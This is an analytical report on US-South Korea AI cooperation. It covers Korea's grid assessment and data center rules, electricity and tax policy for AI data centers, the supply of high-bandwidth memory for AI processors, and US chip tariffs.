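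### Where the two governments' aims conflict

Washington wants to sell American AI, attract investment and keep advanced technology away from China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* (2025) lists American jobs, energy dominance and leadership in technology among the aims of the Korea visit. Seoul wants processors, capital, access to the American market and a role in the supply chain that others cannot easily fill.

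There is a good case that these aims fit together. Kim (2026), in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the AI race now depends on deploying AI, and that Korea's chips, factories and digital infrastructure can help put American innovation to practical use. The chip orders from San Francisco support his argument, because American companies need more memory than they can easily get and Korean companies want to sell it.

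Capital is harder to share. Korea may have to send the US $20 billion in a year, or about 30 trillion won. That is more than the 21.3 trillion won the government proposed for the 2027 budget category that contains the megaprojects. The two sums are not the same kind of spending, since Korea hopes to recover the money it invests in the US. Still, Korean officials have to find dollars for American projects while asking foreigners to finance Korean ones. Under the fact sheet, Korea can request a change in timing if the payments threaten to destabilize the won, but the US only has to consider the request.

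The governments also want some of the same factories, and every plant SK Hynix builds in America uses money and engineers that it could have used in Korea. In early November, Reuters reported resistance to the company's potential $45 billion investment in New York. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026), published in Asia Times, discusses the case.

The US wants its AI stack to become the standard in Asia, but the Korean government wants Korean chips and software to have priority in the megaproject data centers. Korea promised in the fact sheet not to discriminate against US companies in its digital rules. An American supplier that lost an order under the priority policy might try to invoke that promise, though it is unclear whether it covers such purchases.

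The fact sheet never mentions China by name, but in it both sides agreed to act against "unfair and non-market policies" and to strengthen their rules on inbound and outbound investment. Those rules could be costly for Samsung and SK Hynix, which both make memory chips in China.

Kratsios and Lee even disagree about the right forum for AI cooperation. When Kratsios signed the Japanese version of the technology deal, he said the US rejects "global governance of AI innovation" and prefers bilateral agreements. Nine months later, in his San Francisco speech, Lee proposed a framework for global cooperation.

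### What Ha can deliver

Other people run each of these arrangements for Korea:

| Arrangement | Who handles it in Korea | What a US company might get |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Prosperity Deal | Science ministry | A hearing on exports, standards and data hosting |
| Investment memorandum | Industry ministry | Korean capital for projects in the US |
| Pax Silica | Foreign ministry | Little yet beyond talks between governments |
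| San Francisco deals | Mainly the companies | Memory chips and data center partners |

The industry minister chairs the committee that carries out the investment memorandum. Officials from the finance and foreign ministries and three state financial institutions attended its first meeting in February, according to Financial News' *Korea–US Strategic Investment Temporary Task System Launched, Implementation Committee Forms Working Group* (2026). The article does not list Ha's council among the participants.

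AMCHAM has met officials with more direct authority than Ha. *Korea eyes energy for 1st project under $350 bil. US investment plan* (Jun, 2026) reported, when Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol came to AMCHAM's lunch in August, that the government would double the limits on foreign banks' currency borrowing and cash pooling. That change specifically benefits some AMCHAM members and falls within Koo's brief, while Ha has nothing comparable to offer.

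He can still help, for example by asking the science minister to take an American company's data hosting problem to the working group, or by introducing an American investor to SK Telecom. Both involve getting someone else to act, which would work best where the president already wants the same result.

Ha cannot promise an allocation of memory chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix decide whom they supply. He also cannot change US tariffs, choose projects for Korea's $200 billion or guarantee an American company equal treatment in another ministry's procurement. His own main need is for American companies to invest in Korea, and the agreements don't help him much with that because none of them obliges a company to do so.

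If Ha disappoints them, American companies can take their complaints to Washington instead. Lim (2026) reports in *AmCham hosts US envoy, military chief for security, economic talks* that the economic discussion at an AMCHAM lunch with Ambassador Steel and the commander of US forces in Korea on 21 October included regulatory predictability and fair competition in the digital sector. Washington can back a complaint with the threat of tariffs, which gives Korean ministries a reason to listen that Ha cannot give them.

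## What stands between an investor and a working AI data center in Korea?

American companies have made few specific commitments to build AI data centers in Korea, and nearly all of the money is Amazon's. More than half of that money is for sites near Seoul, where the government made it harder to get electricity in November 2026. The rules for investors who go to the provinces will ease in March 2027, but the power lines they need will still have to be built.

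### What American companies have committed

AWS was building in Korea well before the megaprojects. According to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center*, the company already ran a data center in Seoul, had begun a second in Incheon in late 2023, and had pledged 7.85 trillion won for cloud infrastructure by 2027. In June 2025 it added about $4 billion for the Ulsan project with SK.

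The largest pledge came in October 2025, when AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, met President Lee in Gyeongju. Free Malaysia Today's *Amazon to invest US$5bil in South Korea’s AI data centres* (2025) quotes Lee's office saying that AWS would invest more than $5 billion by 2031, including in new AI data centers in Incheon and Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest Another $5 Billion in South Korea Data Centers* (2025) reported that this money is in addition to the Ulsan project, and Total Telecom's *AWS piles further $5bn into South Korean data centres* put the total at $9 billion. That is roughly 12 trillion won, or about 2% of what the first phase of the data center megaproject would cost. It is unclear how much of the older 7.85 trillion won pledge overlaps with this total.

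The Ulsan data center is the most advanced of the American projects. SK is building it with AWS at a construction cost of 7 trillion won and aims to have it running by the end of 2027, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최태원 SK 회장 “글로벌 빅테크 기업과 AI 데이터센터 협업 속도 빨라”* (2026).

SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, told reporters in September that Ulsan had secured almost 900 megawatts. *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능"* (김, 2026) describes this as a further expansion, not yet announced by SK, beyond the building now going up. *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK Telecom wants to bring the whole site to 1 gigawatt, so the part under construction is probably about 100 megawatts. There is no clear public evidence that AWS or anyone else has signed up for the expansion.

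President Lee visited the site on 21 November, four days before Ha met the American companies. He said he expected Ulsan to encourage more investment by global AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026). He also said the government would help with a shortage of construction workers for advanced facilities. That shortage could get worse if the chip plants and data centers are all built at the same time.

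Other American plans are much vaguer. In October 2025 the presidential office announced that OpenAI would build two data centers with Samsung and SK (Invezz, *Amazon's AWS to fuel South Korea's AI hub with new $5 billion investment*, 2025), but little is public about their progress. The joint data center investment from the San Francisco summit is no more definite. Of the seven companies at the roundtable, only AWS appears to have an announced data center project in Korea.

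### How a site gets its power

A large data center in Korea gets electricity in three steps:

1. The developer tells the state-controlled utility, KEPCO, where it wants power, from what date and how much. KEPCO checks the nearby substations and lines and replies whether it can supply the site.
2. A developer that wants 10 megawatts or more then needs a grid impact assessment. It sends the climate and energy ministry a report on the project's effect on the grid, its plans to reduce that effect (with batteries or its own generators, for example) and its ability to carry the project through. A committee at the ministry decides.
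3. If the project passes, the developer applies for the electricity, signs a contract and is eventually connected.

The ministry has run the assessment since August 2024, at first as a pilot, to keep large users from crowding onto the full grid around Seoul. 김 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 속도전에 전력 문턱이 낮아진다*, an article in the weekly Hankyoreh 21, used figures that a member of parliament had obtained from the ministry and KEPCO to count how many data centers got through each step in the first two years:

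| Stage reached | Projects | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to KEPCO | 999 | 82 |
| KEPCO replied that it could supply them | 577 | 45.6 |
| Passed the ministry's review | 59 | 5.9 |

Only about 7% of the requested capacity passed, and most of the projects that didn't pass had not reached the ministry's committee. Outside the capital region (Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi), the committee considered 61 projects and turned down 11. By August 2026, over 500 developers had heard from KEPCO that power was available but had not passed a review. Most of them had probably never submitted a report. Some will still be preparing one. Others may have applied for several sites intending to use only one, and 김 warns that the 82 gigawatts probably include duplicates.

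Developers mostly want to build near Seoul. Only 340 of the 999 applications were for sites outside the capital region. If all 50 provincial projects that the committee did not reject were approved, only nine of the 59 approvals went to the capital region.

### The rules of November 2026

Two ministries changed these rules in opposite directions within one week in November. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens power grid rules for Seoul data centres, eases regional development* treats both changes as part of one policy to spread large electricity users more evenly across the country.

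The climate ministry moved first. On 16 November it put the assessment on a permanent footing and raised the pass mark for data centers in the capital region from 70 points to 75. 이 (2026), in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*, sets out the scoring:

- Technical criteria are worth 55 points. Spare supply capacity counts for 25, the difficulty of securing more for 20, and the developer's measures to limit its impact for 10.
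- Non-technical criteria are worth 45. The project's power self-sufficiency, its economic and social benefits, its fit with power policy and its contribution to national policy count for 10 each, and its stability for 5.
- The ministry adds 5 points for a site outside the capital region and adds or subtracts up to 15 according to the project's effect on the spread of demand. There are smaller bonuses and deductions as well.

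The higher mark also applies to developers who had submitted their reports but not yet received a decision. Developers can no longer transfer an approval, a rule meant to deter companies from applying for power without intending to build.

Four days later the science ministry published a draft decree for the special act on AI data centers. Parliament had passed the act with support from both main parties, and it takes effect on 10 March 2027. The ministry is taking comments on the draft until 30 December and has scheduled a public hearing for 9 December, so details may change. The account of the draft below comes from 박 (2026), *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*.

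To qualify as an AI data center, a site needs AI processors with the power and cooling to run them. The racks that hold those processors must draw at least 5 megawatts, or at least 250 kilowatts if they make up at least half of the site's computing load. The site's total power must also be no more than 1.5 times what its computing equipment uses, measured at the design stage. A large modern site can easily meet these requirements. Colocation centers, whose owners rent space, power and cooling to other companies, qualify too.

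The main benefit is an exemption from the grid impact assessment for qualifying sites of up to 50 megawatts outside the capital region. Larger sites would get a fast track, in which the two ministries plan to assess megaprojects first, along with any project that uses a new procedure for handling permits together. In special AI data center zones, developers would skip the non-technical part of the assessment. The fast track and the zone rule still need a revised notice from the climate ministry.

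The procedure for handling permits together gives Ha's council a formal role it has lacked so far. When a developer applies, the science ministry has 7 days to send the documents to the other agencies, which have 10 days to reply. If they miss the deadline, the ministry can go ahead with the documents it has. It then has up to 30 days to review the application before the council votes on it. The agencies begin the actual permit procedures only after that vote, so the roughly 47 days come before permitting and don't limit how long it takes. The council also votes on which areas become special zones. An American investor with a stalled project would therefore have a better reason to approach Ha in 2027 than in November 2026.

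The draft also contains smaller concessions. Data centers have few staff and visitors, so they could provide at least 20% less parking than other buildings of the same size. When calculating how much public art they must install, developers could exclude all computer-room floor area in the provinces and half of it near Seoul. In the special zones, national and local governments could build or subsidize roads, energy storage, fast data links and housing improvements.

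The 50-megawatt limit was a victory for the climate ministry, since the science ministry reportedly favored 100 megawatts in October. In Hankyoreh 21, Kim tested both limits on the 340 provincial applications. A 100-megawatt limit would have exempted 74% of the projects and 42% of the capacity from review, while a 50-megawatt limit would exempt 32% of the projects and 10% of the capacity. These are upper estimates, because they assume that every applicant would qualify as an AI data center. The median application was for 80 megawatts, so the exemption helps smaller developers and does little for the companies the president most wants to attract.

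### Three imaginary projects

A company that wants a 40-megawatt site in a provincial city currently needs a grid impact assessment. From March 2027 it won't, provided that it files a construction notice and names a starting date within a year. It will still have to apply to KEPCO for electricity, and if the local substation is full, it will have to wait for a larger one. If the company later adds another 20 megawatts, the site will be over the limit, and the draft has no special rules for centers that grow in stages. *AI 데이터센터 구축 문턱 낮아진다* (한, 2026) reports that industry representatives raised this gap.

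A 1-gigawatt site in the provinces faces the full assessment, with a pass mark of 70. It would get 5 extra points for its location and could get up to 15 more for drawing demand away from Seoul. If it belongs to a megaproject or uses the joint permit procedure, the ministry would consider it early. In a special zone it would face only the technical criteria, which total 55 points, so the ministry will need a different pass mark there. The review is unlikely to be the slowest part. 한 notes that new transmission lines and substations have their own procedures and construction periods, which a quick assessment would not shorten. For a project of this size, a power supply date from KEPCO would matter more than an early review.

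A company that wants 100 megawatts near Seoul is in the worst position. If its chosen site has no spare capacity, it loses 25 points and can score at most 75 before bonuses and deductions. The old pass mark allowed it to lose another five points, but now it needs a perfect score on everything else. It would also struggle to get full marks on the criterion for how difficult new capacity is to secure, and it may lose points for adding to the concentration of demand. Batteries and on-site generators would help only with the criterion on limiting its impact, which is worth 10 points. The company could pass if it found one of the few places with room on the grid, but otherwise its realistic choices are to move or give up.

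AWS has pledged $5 billion for this region, but no clear public evidence shows whether its planned sites in Incheon and Gyeonggi have passed the assessment. If they have not, the new mark applies to them even if AWS submitted its reports before 16 November.

### Donghae

On 28 November, three days after the roundtable, GS Group broke ground on a data center in Donghae, on the east coast. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽* that it was the first gigawatt-class data center in the megaprojects to begin construction. President Lee and Ha both attended. GS plans to build 2.4 gigawatts in two equal phases, opening the first in stages from 2028 and completing it in 2029. GS started more than a year ahead of the government's general target for construction and did not need the special act to do so.

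The whole project could cost up to 120 trillion won including processors and memory, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). That is 50 trillion won per gigawatt, somewhat less than the roughly 65 trillion implied by the plans for the overall megaproject. Lee said at the ceremony that the site would help attract early investment from global companies. Neither he nor GS appears to have named an American tenant.

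Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export growth* (2026) reports that GS chose Donghae for the region's abundant power generation. This is a good reason, because a data center near power stations needs less new transmission, the cause of delays at large sites elsewhere.

The first phase would still use a lot of electricity. Running at full load all year, its 1.2 gigawatts would consume about 10.5 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 1.9% of the roughly 550 TWh sold nationwide in 2024, according to KEPCO's official statistics. The 18.4 gigawatts that the government wants by 2035 would consume about 161 TWh at full load, or 29% of 2024 sales. Real consumption would be lower, because data centers seldom run at full load and some of the capacity may never be built. Even half of that 161 TWh would require a great deal of new generation.

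### How much of the demand is real?

Both near Seoul and in the provinces, a serious investor competes for grid capacity with projects that may never be built. *AIDC·반도체 산단에 ‘전력 허수 경보’* (김, 2026) reports two figures often cited as evidence. By the end of 2023, developers had requested power for 732 new data centers to be built by 2029, with a combined capacity of 49.4 gigawatts. An audit at KEPCO found that 67.7% of the notices KEPCO had received about future electricity use were not genuine.

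These two figures can't be combined to estimate that about 16 gigawatts of the demand is real. The 67.7% is the share of notices that were false, regardless of how much power each one requested, and a speculator has little reason to apply for the same amount as a company with customers. The 49.4 gigawatts is the total that developers requested almost three years ago, before the grid impact assessment existed. It is neither a forecast nor a total for approved sites.

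The newer Hankyoreh 21 figures are better evidence because they track applications through the process, but they are also inconclusive, since a project that has not passed yet may still be genuine. The most reliable figure is the 5.9 gigawatts that had passed by August 2026, which is more than twice the capacity of all data centers now operating in Korea but less than a third of the government's 2035 target.

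The problem is likely to move to the provinces as the rules there become easier. 최 (2026), in *“AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*, found in September that data centers made up 93% of the capacity in assessment applications, and that an early outline of the decree did nothing to stop developers from obtaining permission and leaving it unused. The November draft addresses this with the one-year limit on the starting date. The limit is a fairly weak safeguard, because a developer can name a date and then miss it. The science ministry says it will consider further legislation if the market requires it.

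### Electricity prices and tax credits

Data centers in Korea pay the general electricity tariff rather than the industrial one. *AI 데이터센터 전용요금제 '감감무소식'…1원 차이에 연 87억6000만원* (서, 2026) reports that the general tariff rose by 35% in four years, to about 173 won per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2025. At that price, electricity for the first phase at Donghae would cost about 1.8 trillion won a year at full load. For a 1-gigawatt site, each additional won per kilowatt-hour adds 8.76 billion won to the annual bill.

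In August the government said it would introduce its promised electricity rate for AI data centers before the end of 2026. By late September it had not published a design or set a hearing date. It had designed a regional rate that would cut industrial electricity prices in the south by up to 18 won per kilowatt-hour. The full cut would save a 1-gigawatt data center about 158 billion won a year, but data centers don't qualify because they are billed as general customers, not industrial ones. Cho Kyoung-tae, an opposition lawmaker, said that talk of attracting big technology companies was an illusion without a plan for their power use and prices.

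The delay may be political. In October the climate minister, Kim Sung-hwan, said he would design the tariff so that households and other businesses did not pay more, according to 이데일리's *김성환 “AIDC 전용요금제 도입해도 다른 전기요금 인상 없도록”* (2026). If other customers don't pay for the new lines, the data centers or KEPCO must, which leaves less room for the discount that investors were led to expect.

The industry's main complaint about tax is that support depends on who uses the building. 홍 (2026), in *AIDC 세액공제, 반도체 수준으로 높여야*, reported on a debate in parliament on 4 December. A company that builds an AI data center and runs its own services there can deduct 15% of its investment from its taxes, compared with 20% for chipmakers. The owner of a colocation center gets about 1%, because the tax rules treat the business as ordinary property rental. If the full 7 trillion won cost of construction at Ulsan qualified,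 the difference between 15% and 1% would be almost 1 trillion won.

Lee Young-tak, who leads SK Telecom's data center business, argued at the debate that the 15% credit is poorly targeted, because few companies can afford both to build a center and to run all the services in it. He said a 1-gigawatt center would generate 800 billion won a year in corporate tax, so the state would recover its money, though that assumes a very profitable site. Cho Young-im, a professor at Gachon University, made a stronger argument that a company starting now may finish too late to claim much of the credit, which expires in 2029, because securing land, permits and power takes more than three years.

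The government has not rejected these requests. In November a parliamentary subcommittee asked it to consider a credit for the main equipment in colocation centers, but left open whether the rate should be 1% or closer to 15%. The science ministry in effect agrees with the companies. One of its officials said at the debate that it was passing the industry's case to the finance ministry, which has to find the money.

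When grid voltage dips, a data center switches to its backup supply to protect its servers, which can instantly cut a gigawatt of demand. Jeong Jae-jeong, an electrical engineer at Kyungpook National University, called for a grid code requiring data center operators to tell the grid controller in advance when they would disconnect and how fast they would reconnect. He said this would mostly need software changes. The climate ministry's representative agreed that Korea needs such a code, because a blackout on its single national grid would be very costly for industry. The science ministry worries that the code could become another burden on investors.

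### Objections to the new rules

Data center companies immediately protested the higher pass mark near Seoul, saying it was unfair to hold one industry to a stricter standard. The climate ministry answers that data centers draw large amounts of power around the clock and that the capital's grid cannot take many more of them. An editorial in the Electronic Times, *데이터센터 분산·배치 기술로 평가하라* (2026), accepted the rule's aim but argued that it amounts to a ban. It proposed admitting sites near Seoul if they use very efficient equipment and cooling, and judging provincial sites on their technology too instead of approving them because of their location. The ministry's case is stronger on the immediate problem, since even an efficient 100-megawatt site needs 100 megawatts that the local substation may not have. But the editorial is right that the scoring gives developers little reward for efficiency.

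Energy campaigners object to exempting provincial projects from review. Lee Heon-seok of the group Energy Justice Actions told Hankyoreh 21 that provincial grids also have little room, that large new users make the assessment more necessary there, and that the public will end up paying. Some evidence supports him, since the committee had rejected 3 provincial projects that would now escape review. But those projects totaled only 0.12 gigawatts, so the exemption alone is unlikely to overload the national grid. It could still strain a local grid if several exempt projects are built in the same town.

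Korea's climate requirements for data centers are looser than those in some other countries. German law sets a target for new sites to use no more than 1.2 times the power their computing equipment uses, though parliament is considering loosening other parts of the law. To connect to the grid in Ireland, a site must get 80% of its annual power from renewable sources within six years of opening. The Korean draft has a looser efficiency limit than Germany's, and none of its reported conditions concerns renewable energy. Park Ji-hye, the ruling-party lawmaker who obtained the assessment figures, is preparing a bill on efficiency, renewable power and the disclosure of electricity use. If it passes, investors who plan around today's rules may face extra costs later.

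There is little public sign of organized opposition from residents at Donghae or Ulsan. The special act provides for consulting people who live near a data center, but the science ministry will not issue the guidelines until the first half of 2027, after work at both sites has begun.

### Do foreign operators get the same terms?

On paper, the rules appear to treat foreign and Korean investors alike. None of the reported conditions in the draft decree depends on the owner's nationality, and a Korean company that wants 100 megawatts near Seoul needs the same 75 points as AWS. A foreign company can also rent space in a Korean-owned center without the owner losing its status under the act.

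In practice the terms differ for Korean and foreign investors, and not all the differences favor Koreans. The fast track gives priority to the megaprojects, which Korean groups are building. A foreign developer would have to go through the joint permit procedure and a vote of Ha's council to get the same treatment. The assessment awards 10 points for contribution to national policy, which the ministry could use to favor a site that will run Korean chips or models, though there is no evidence that it has. A foreign operator also needs a separate security certification to sell cloud services to public bodies, so it may find it harder to find customers for a new site.

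The 15% tax credit, by contrast, favors companies that can afford to build a data center and use all of it, as Amazon can more easily than most Korean operators. AWS might therefore get more tax relief at a site of its own than SK would get for renting space to AWS. But AWS's own planned sites are in Incheon and Gyeonggi, where the credit won't help unless AWS can first get power.

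## How do American and Korean strengths fit together in chips and factories?

At the roundtable, James Kim said that American and Korean strengths in AI, chips and manufacturing are complementary. He is largely right about memory chips, because the leading American AI processors depend on memory that comes mostly from two Korean companies. There is less evidence that he is right about factories. In both industries, each government is also trying to acquire what the other country already has. Less than a day after Kim spoke, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) cited Korea's planned chip plants as a reason for new tariffs.

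### From an American design to a finished server

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a processor that AI companies have been installing since 2025, takes a long route to a data center:

1. Nvidia's engineers in California design the processor and the software that runs on it.
2. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, prints the circuits on silicon wafers, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.
3. SK Hynix and its competitors make high-bandwidth memory from DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers.
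4. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. This step is called advanced packaging.
5. Companies such as Foxconn build the finished parts into servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico.

So Korea and the US can't build this processor without Taiwan, which does most of the manufacturing but was left out of Kim's remark. Samsung could in principle do TSMC's job, since it makes memory, manufactures chips for other companies and packages them, but its share of contract manufacturing is far smaller than TSMC's. Its best-known recent success is a $16.5 billion order from Tesla in July 2025, which it plans to fill at a plant in Taylor, Texas.

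Some Koreans worry that their country's place in this chain is too narrow. Kim Sung-han said at a Korea Times panel in October that Korea relies heavily on HBM, and he called for a broader ecosystem that includes advanced packaging, according to Nam (2026), in *[ROUNDTABLE] Korea's blueprint*.

### Why memory limits an AI processor

Blackwell Ultra has eight stacks of HBM. Each stack contains 12 layers of DRAM and holds 36 gigabytes (GB), for a total of 288 GB. The processor can read 8,000 GB per second from the stacks, and Nvidia rates it at 15 quadrillion low-precision operations per second.

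Suppose a company uses one of these processors to run a language model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At half a byte each, they take up 200 GB. To write one token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read every parameter and perform about two operations on each.

- Reading takes 200 ÷ 8,000 seconds, or 25 milliseconds.
- Calculating takes 800 billion ÷ 15 quadrillion seconds, or about 0.05 milliseconds.

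The processor can therefore generate at most 40 tokens a second for a single user, and it spends over 99% of that time waiting for data from memory.

Serving many users at once helps, because the processor reads the parameters once and applies them to every conversation. But each conversation also needs its own memory. If a long one takes 2 GB, about 40 fit beside the model. Total output rises to more than 1,100 tokens a second, but memory is still the limit, because the processor takes 35 milliseconds to read 280 GB at each step and only about 2 to do the calculations. In practice, many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and operators spread large models over many processors, which eases the problem but doesn't remove it.

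Nvidia's next design, Rubin, announced in January 2026, also has 288 GB of memory but uses a newer generation, HBM4, to reach 22,000 GB per second. In the single-user example, it could generate 110 tokens a second. Nearly all of that gain comes from faster memory, so Nvidia depends on the memory makers for it.

### Who makes the memory, and why it is scarce

Two Korean companies account for more than 70% of global DRAM sales and 51% of sales of NAND flash, the memory that stores files, according to a USTR document cited in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). The two companies are clearly Samsung and SK Hynix.

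Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 62% of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in early 2026, so its share has probably risen since. Micron is American, so the US has its own supplier, but Micron could not replace the two Korean companies soon.

Memory has been scarce since late 2025, largely because of AI. Micron has estimated that HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so when a manufacturer switches a production line to HBM, it gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it adds. Phones and laptops compete with data centers for what is left. *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* (Faisal, 2026) reports that President Lee used the shortage to answer the USTR on 29 November, arguing that chip prices were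 soaring rather than falling.

That answer is good for 2026 but weaker for the 2030s, when much of the new capacity in southwestern Korea would be running. Memory makers tend to expand together when prices are high and lose money together afterwards. Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won in 2023. A glut would hurt Micron, which sells memory, but benefit Nvidia and AWS, which buy a lot of it. The companies behind "American strengths" therefore have opposing interests in how much Korea builds.

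### Qualcomm, Corning and Korea's own chip designers

Qualcomm is a supplier, customer and competitor of Samsung. Samsung uses Qualcomm processors in many of its phones but also designs its own Exynos processors to replace them. Qualcomm needs contract manufacturers, and Samsung is one. Qualcomm is also entering data centers. Its AI200, announced in October 2025, uses up to 768 GB per card of the cheaper, slower memory found in phones. Samsung and SK Hynix make this memory too, so they could gain even if Qualcomm won orders away from Nvidia.

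Corning's optical fiber connects the servers in a data center, and chipmakers use its specialty glass in some production steps. The company has also made display glass in Korea for many years. Korean companies such as LS Cable sell optical fiber too, but Korean policymakers have not treated fiber as a matter of national independence.

American and Korean companies compete in AI processors. Two Korean startups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design processors for running models that developers have already trained. The government's preference for Korean processors in the megaproject data centers puts the startups in competition with Nvidia and with AWS, which designs its own processors.

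| Processor | Designer | Contract manufacturer | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | Nvidia, US | TSMC | 288 | 8,000 |
| Trainium3 | AWS, US | TSMC | 144 | 4,900 |
| Rebel-Quad | Rebellions, Korea | Samsung | 144 | 4,800 |
| RNGD | FuriosaAI, Korea | TSMC | 48 | 1,500 |

Rebellions' processor is almost identical to Amazon's Trainium in memory. The larger difference is in software and customers. Developers have been writing AI programs for Nvidia's processors for more than 15 years, and Amazon can install Trainium in its own data centers even if no one else wants it. Rebellions has to persuade each buyer to adapt its software.

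In 2025, after about seven months of tests, LG's AI research arm found that FuriosaAI's RNGD chip did 2.25 times as much work per watt as the GPUs it was compared with, and adopted it for LG's own language models. That efficiency could matter more than speed in a country where data centers wait years for power. But Korean chip designers depend on American companies too, because they use design software from Synopsys and Cadence.

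### Nvidia's 260,000 processors

On 31 October 2025, Nvidia announced that Korea would receive more than 260,000 of its processors. The government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor Group would get up to 50,000 each, and Naver 60,000. Korean officials expected the deliveries to take until about 2030.

There appears to be no public running total of how many of the promised GPUs have arrived. The clearest purchase on record is the government's 2025 order of about 13,000 GPUs through three Korean cloud companies. That would be 5% of the promised number, but the government arranged the order before Nvidia's announcement, so it may not count.

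Even if Korea has the right to buy the processors, Nvidia's supply or a lack of data centers with enough power could delay their use. In San Francisco, companies agreed to pursue data centers that would need 5 gigawatts for 2 million GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, 260,000 processors would need about 650 megawatts, a quarter of the capacity of all Korean data centers in 2026.

### Where US chip tariffs stand

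By early December 2026 the US had imposed a tariff on some AI processors and was threatening a wider one. A separate proposal criticizes Korean chipmaking but exempts chips.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on Korean chips |
|---|---|---|
| 25% tariff on certain AI processors | In force since January | Does not cover memory chips sold separately |
| Wider tariff on chips | Threatened | Could hit companies that don't build in the US |
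| Tariff of up to 15% over "excess capacity", or 25% if talks fail | Proposed on 25 November | Chips exempt |

The January tariff covers only logic chips within certain performance and memory bandwidth limits, and it exempts those bound for American data centers. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reported in late August that the Commerce Department had not published a review, due on 1 July, that could end this exemption. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated in a study that ending it would cost about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 American jobs. The association lobbies for technology companies, including Amazon, so its estimate is probably high.

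The exemption matters to Korea because most HBM reaches the US inside other products. SK Hynix sends it to Taiwan, where TSMC attaches it to a processor. A tariff on memory chips alone would not cover this HBM, but a tariff on processors or whole servers would.

The US government has published few details of the wider tariff. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the US would pay nothing and those not building there should expect duties (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). On 4 December President Trump warned of tariffs of up to 300% in some industries. He had just attended a groundbreaking in Arizona, where TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, 2026).

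Korea's trade deal gives it limited protection from US chip tariffs. The deal promises terms no less favorable than those of its competitors, which is why *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026) calls it parity rather than exemption. Taiwan is the competitor that matters. Under terms set with the US in January, Taiwanese chipmakers can import chips tariff-free in proportion to the capacity they build in America. If Korea gets the same terms, Samsung and SK Hynix will have to build in America to benefit.

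The "excess capacity" proposal covers 14 economies and uses Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the US respond to foreign practices it considers unfair. It would add up to 2.5 percentage points for Korean goods that already face a 12.5% tariff over forced labor, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). The published proposal would not apply to chips because Washington handles them under a different law, according to 안's *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (2026), though some reports imply that it would. Other Korean exporters would pay more, partly because of the chipmakers' plans. The USTR will accept comments until 5 January and start hearings on 25 January.

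### Did the state create the extra capacity?

The USTR argues that tax breaks and state support for power and water will produce more chips than the market needs, and names the planned southwestern plants as a prime example. Korea's industry ministry replied on 26 November that companies decide what to build according to demand (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). Three days later, President Lee told journalists that "we're past the point where we can simply leave things to companies" (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). Although he was defending the same plants, his argument makes the ministry's claim harder to believe.

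The ministry still has a reasonable case. Samsung and SK Hynix would pay for the plants themselves, and neither has fully committed to them, which suggests the state isn't forcing them to build. The US also subsidizes chip plants at home and wants the same two companies to build more of them. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, an analysis for CSIS, that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to solve global excess capacity. The US needs its trading partners for that, and 14 of the largest are on the list.

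The ministry says it is not considering major changes to its policies, but it may need American cooperation on the southwestern cluster. The government plans to put the cluster on the site of Gwangju Air Base, which the US Air Force also uses, once military operations have moved elsewhere.

### Plants in America or plants at home

SK Hynix's experience suggests that Washington's own policies can keep Korean chip plants out of America. Its subsidiary Solidigm has dropped the $45 billion plan to build two NAND plants in New York. SK Hynix had hoped to pay for them partly with the proceeds of a larger factory in Dalian, China, but it could not get American licenses to ship more equipment there. In October it had also put off listing Solidigm on a US stock exchange.

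SK Hynix's remaining American project is a $4 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, where it broke ground in August. The plant will package HBM closer to American customers from the second half of 2029, but SK Hynix will presumably still make the DRAM in Korea. Samsung's plants in Texas make processors and other logic chips, not memory. It is unclear whether these plants would spare Samsung's memory chips from a future tariff.

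Lee Jong-hwan, a chip engineer at Sangmyung University, told The Korea Times that Korea should go ahead with its plans at home to keep its technological lead, while staying flexible about adding production lines in America. That is sensible as long as the companies can afford both. In a downturn they would have to choose, and they might keep an American plant that protects them from a tariff rather than one in Gwangju.

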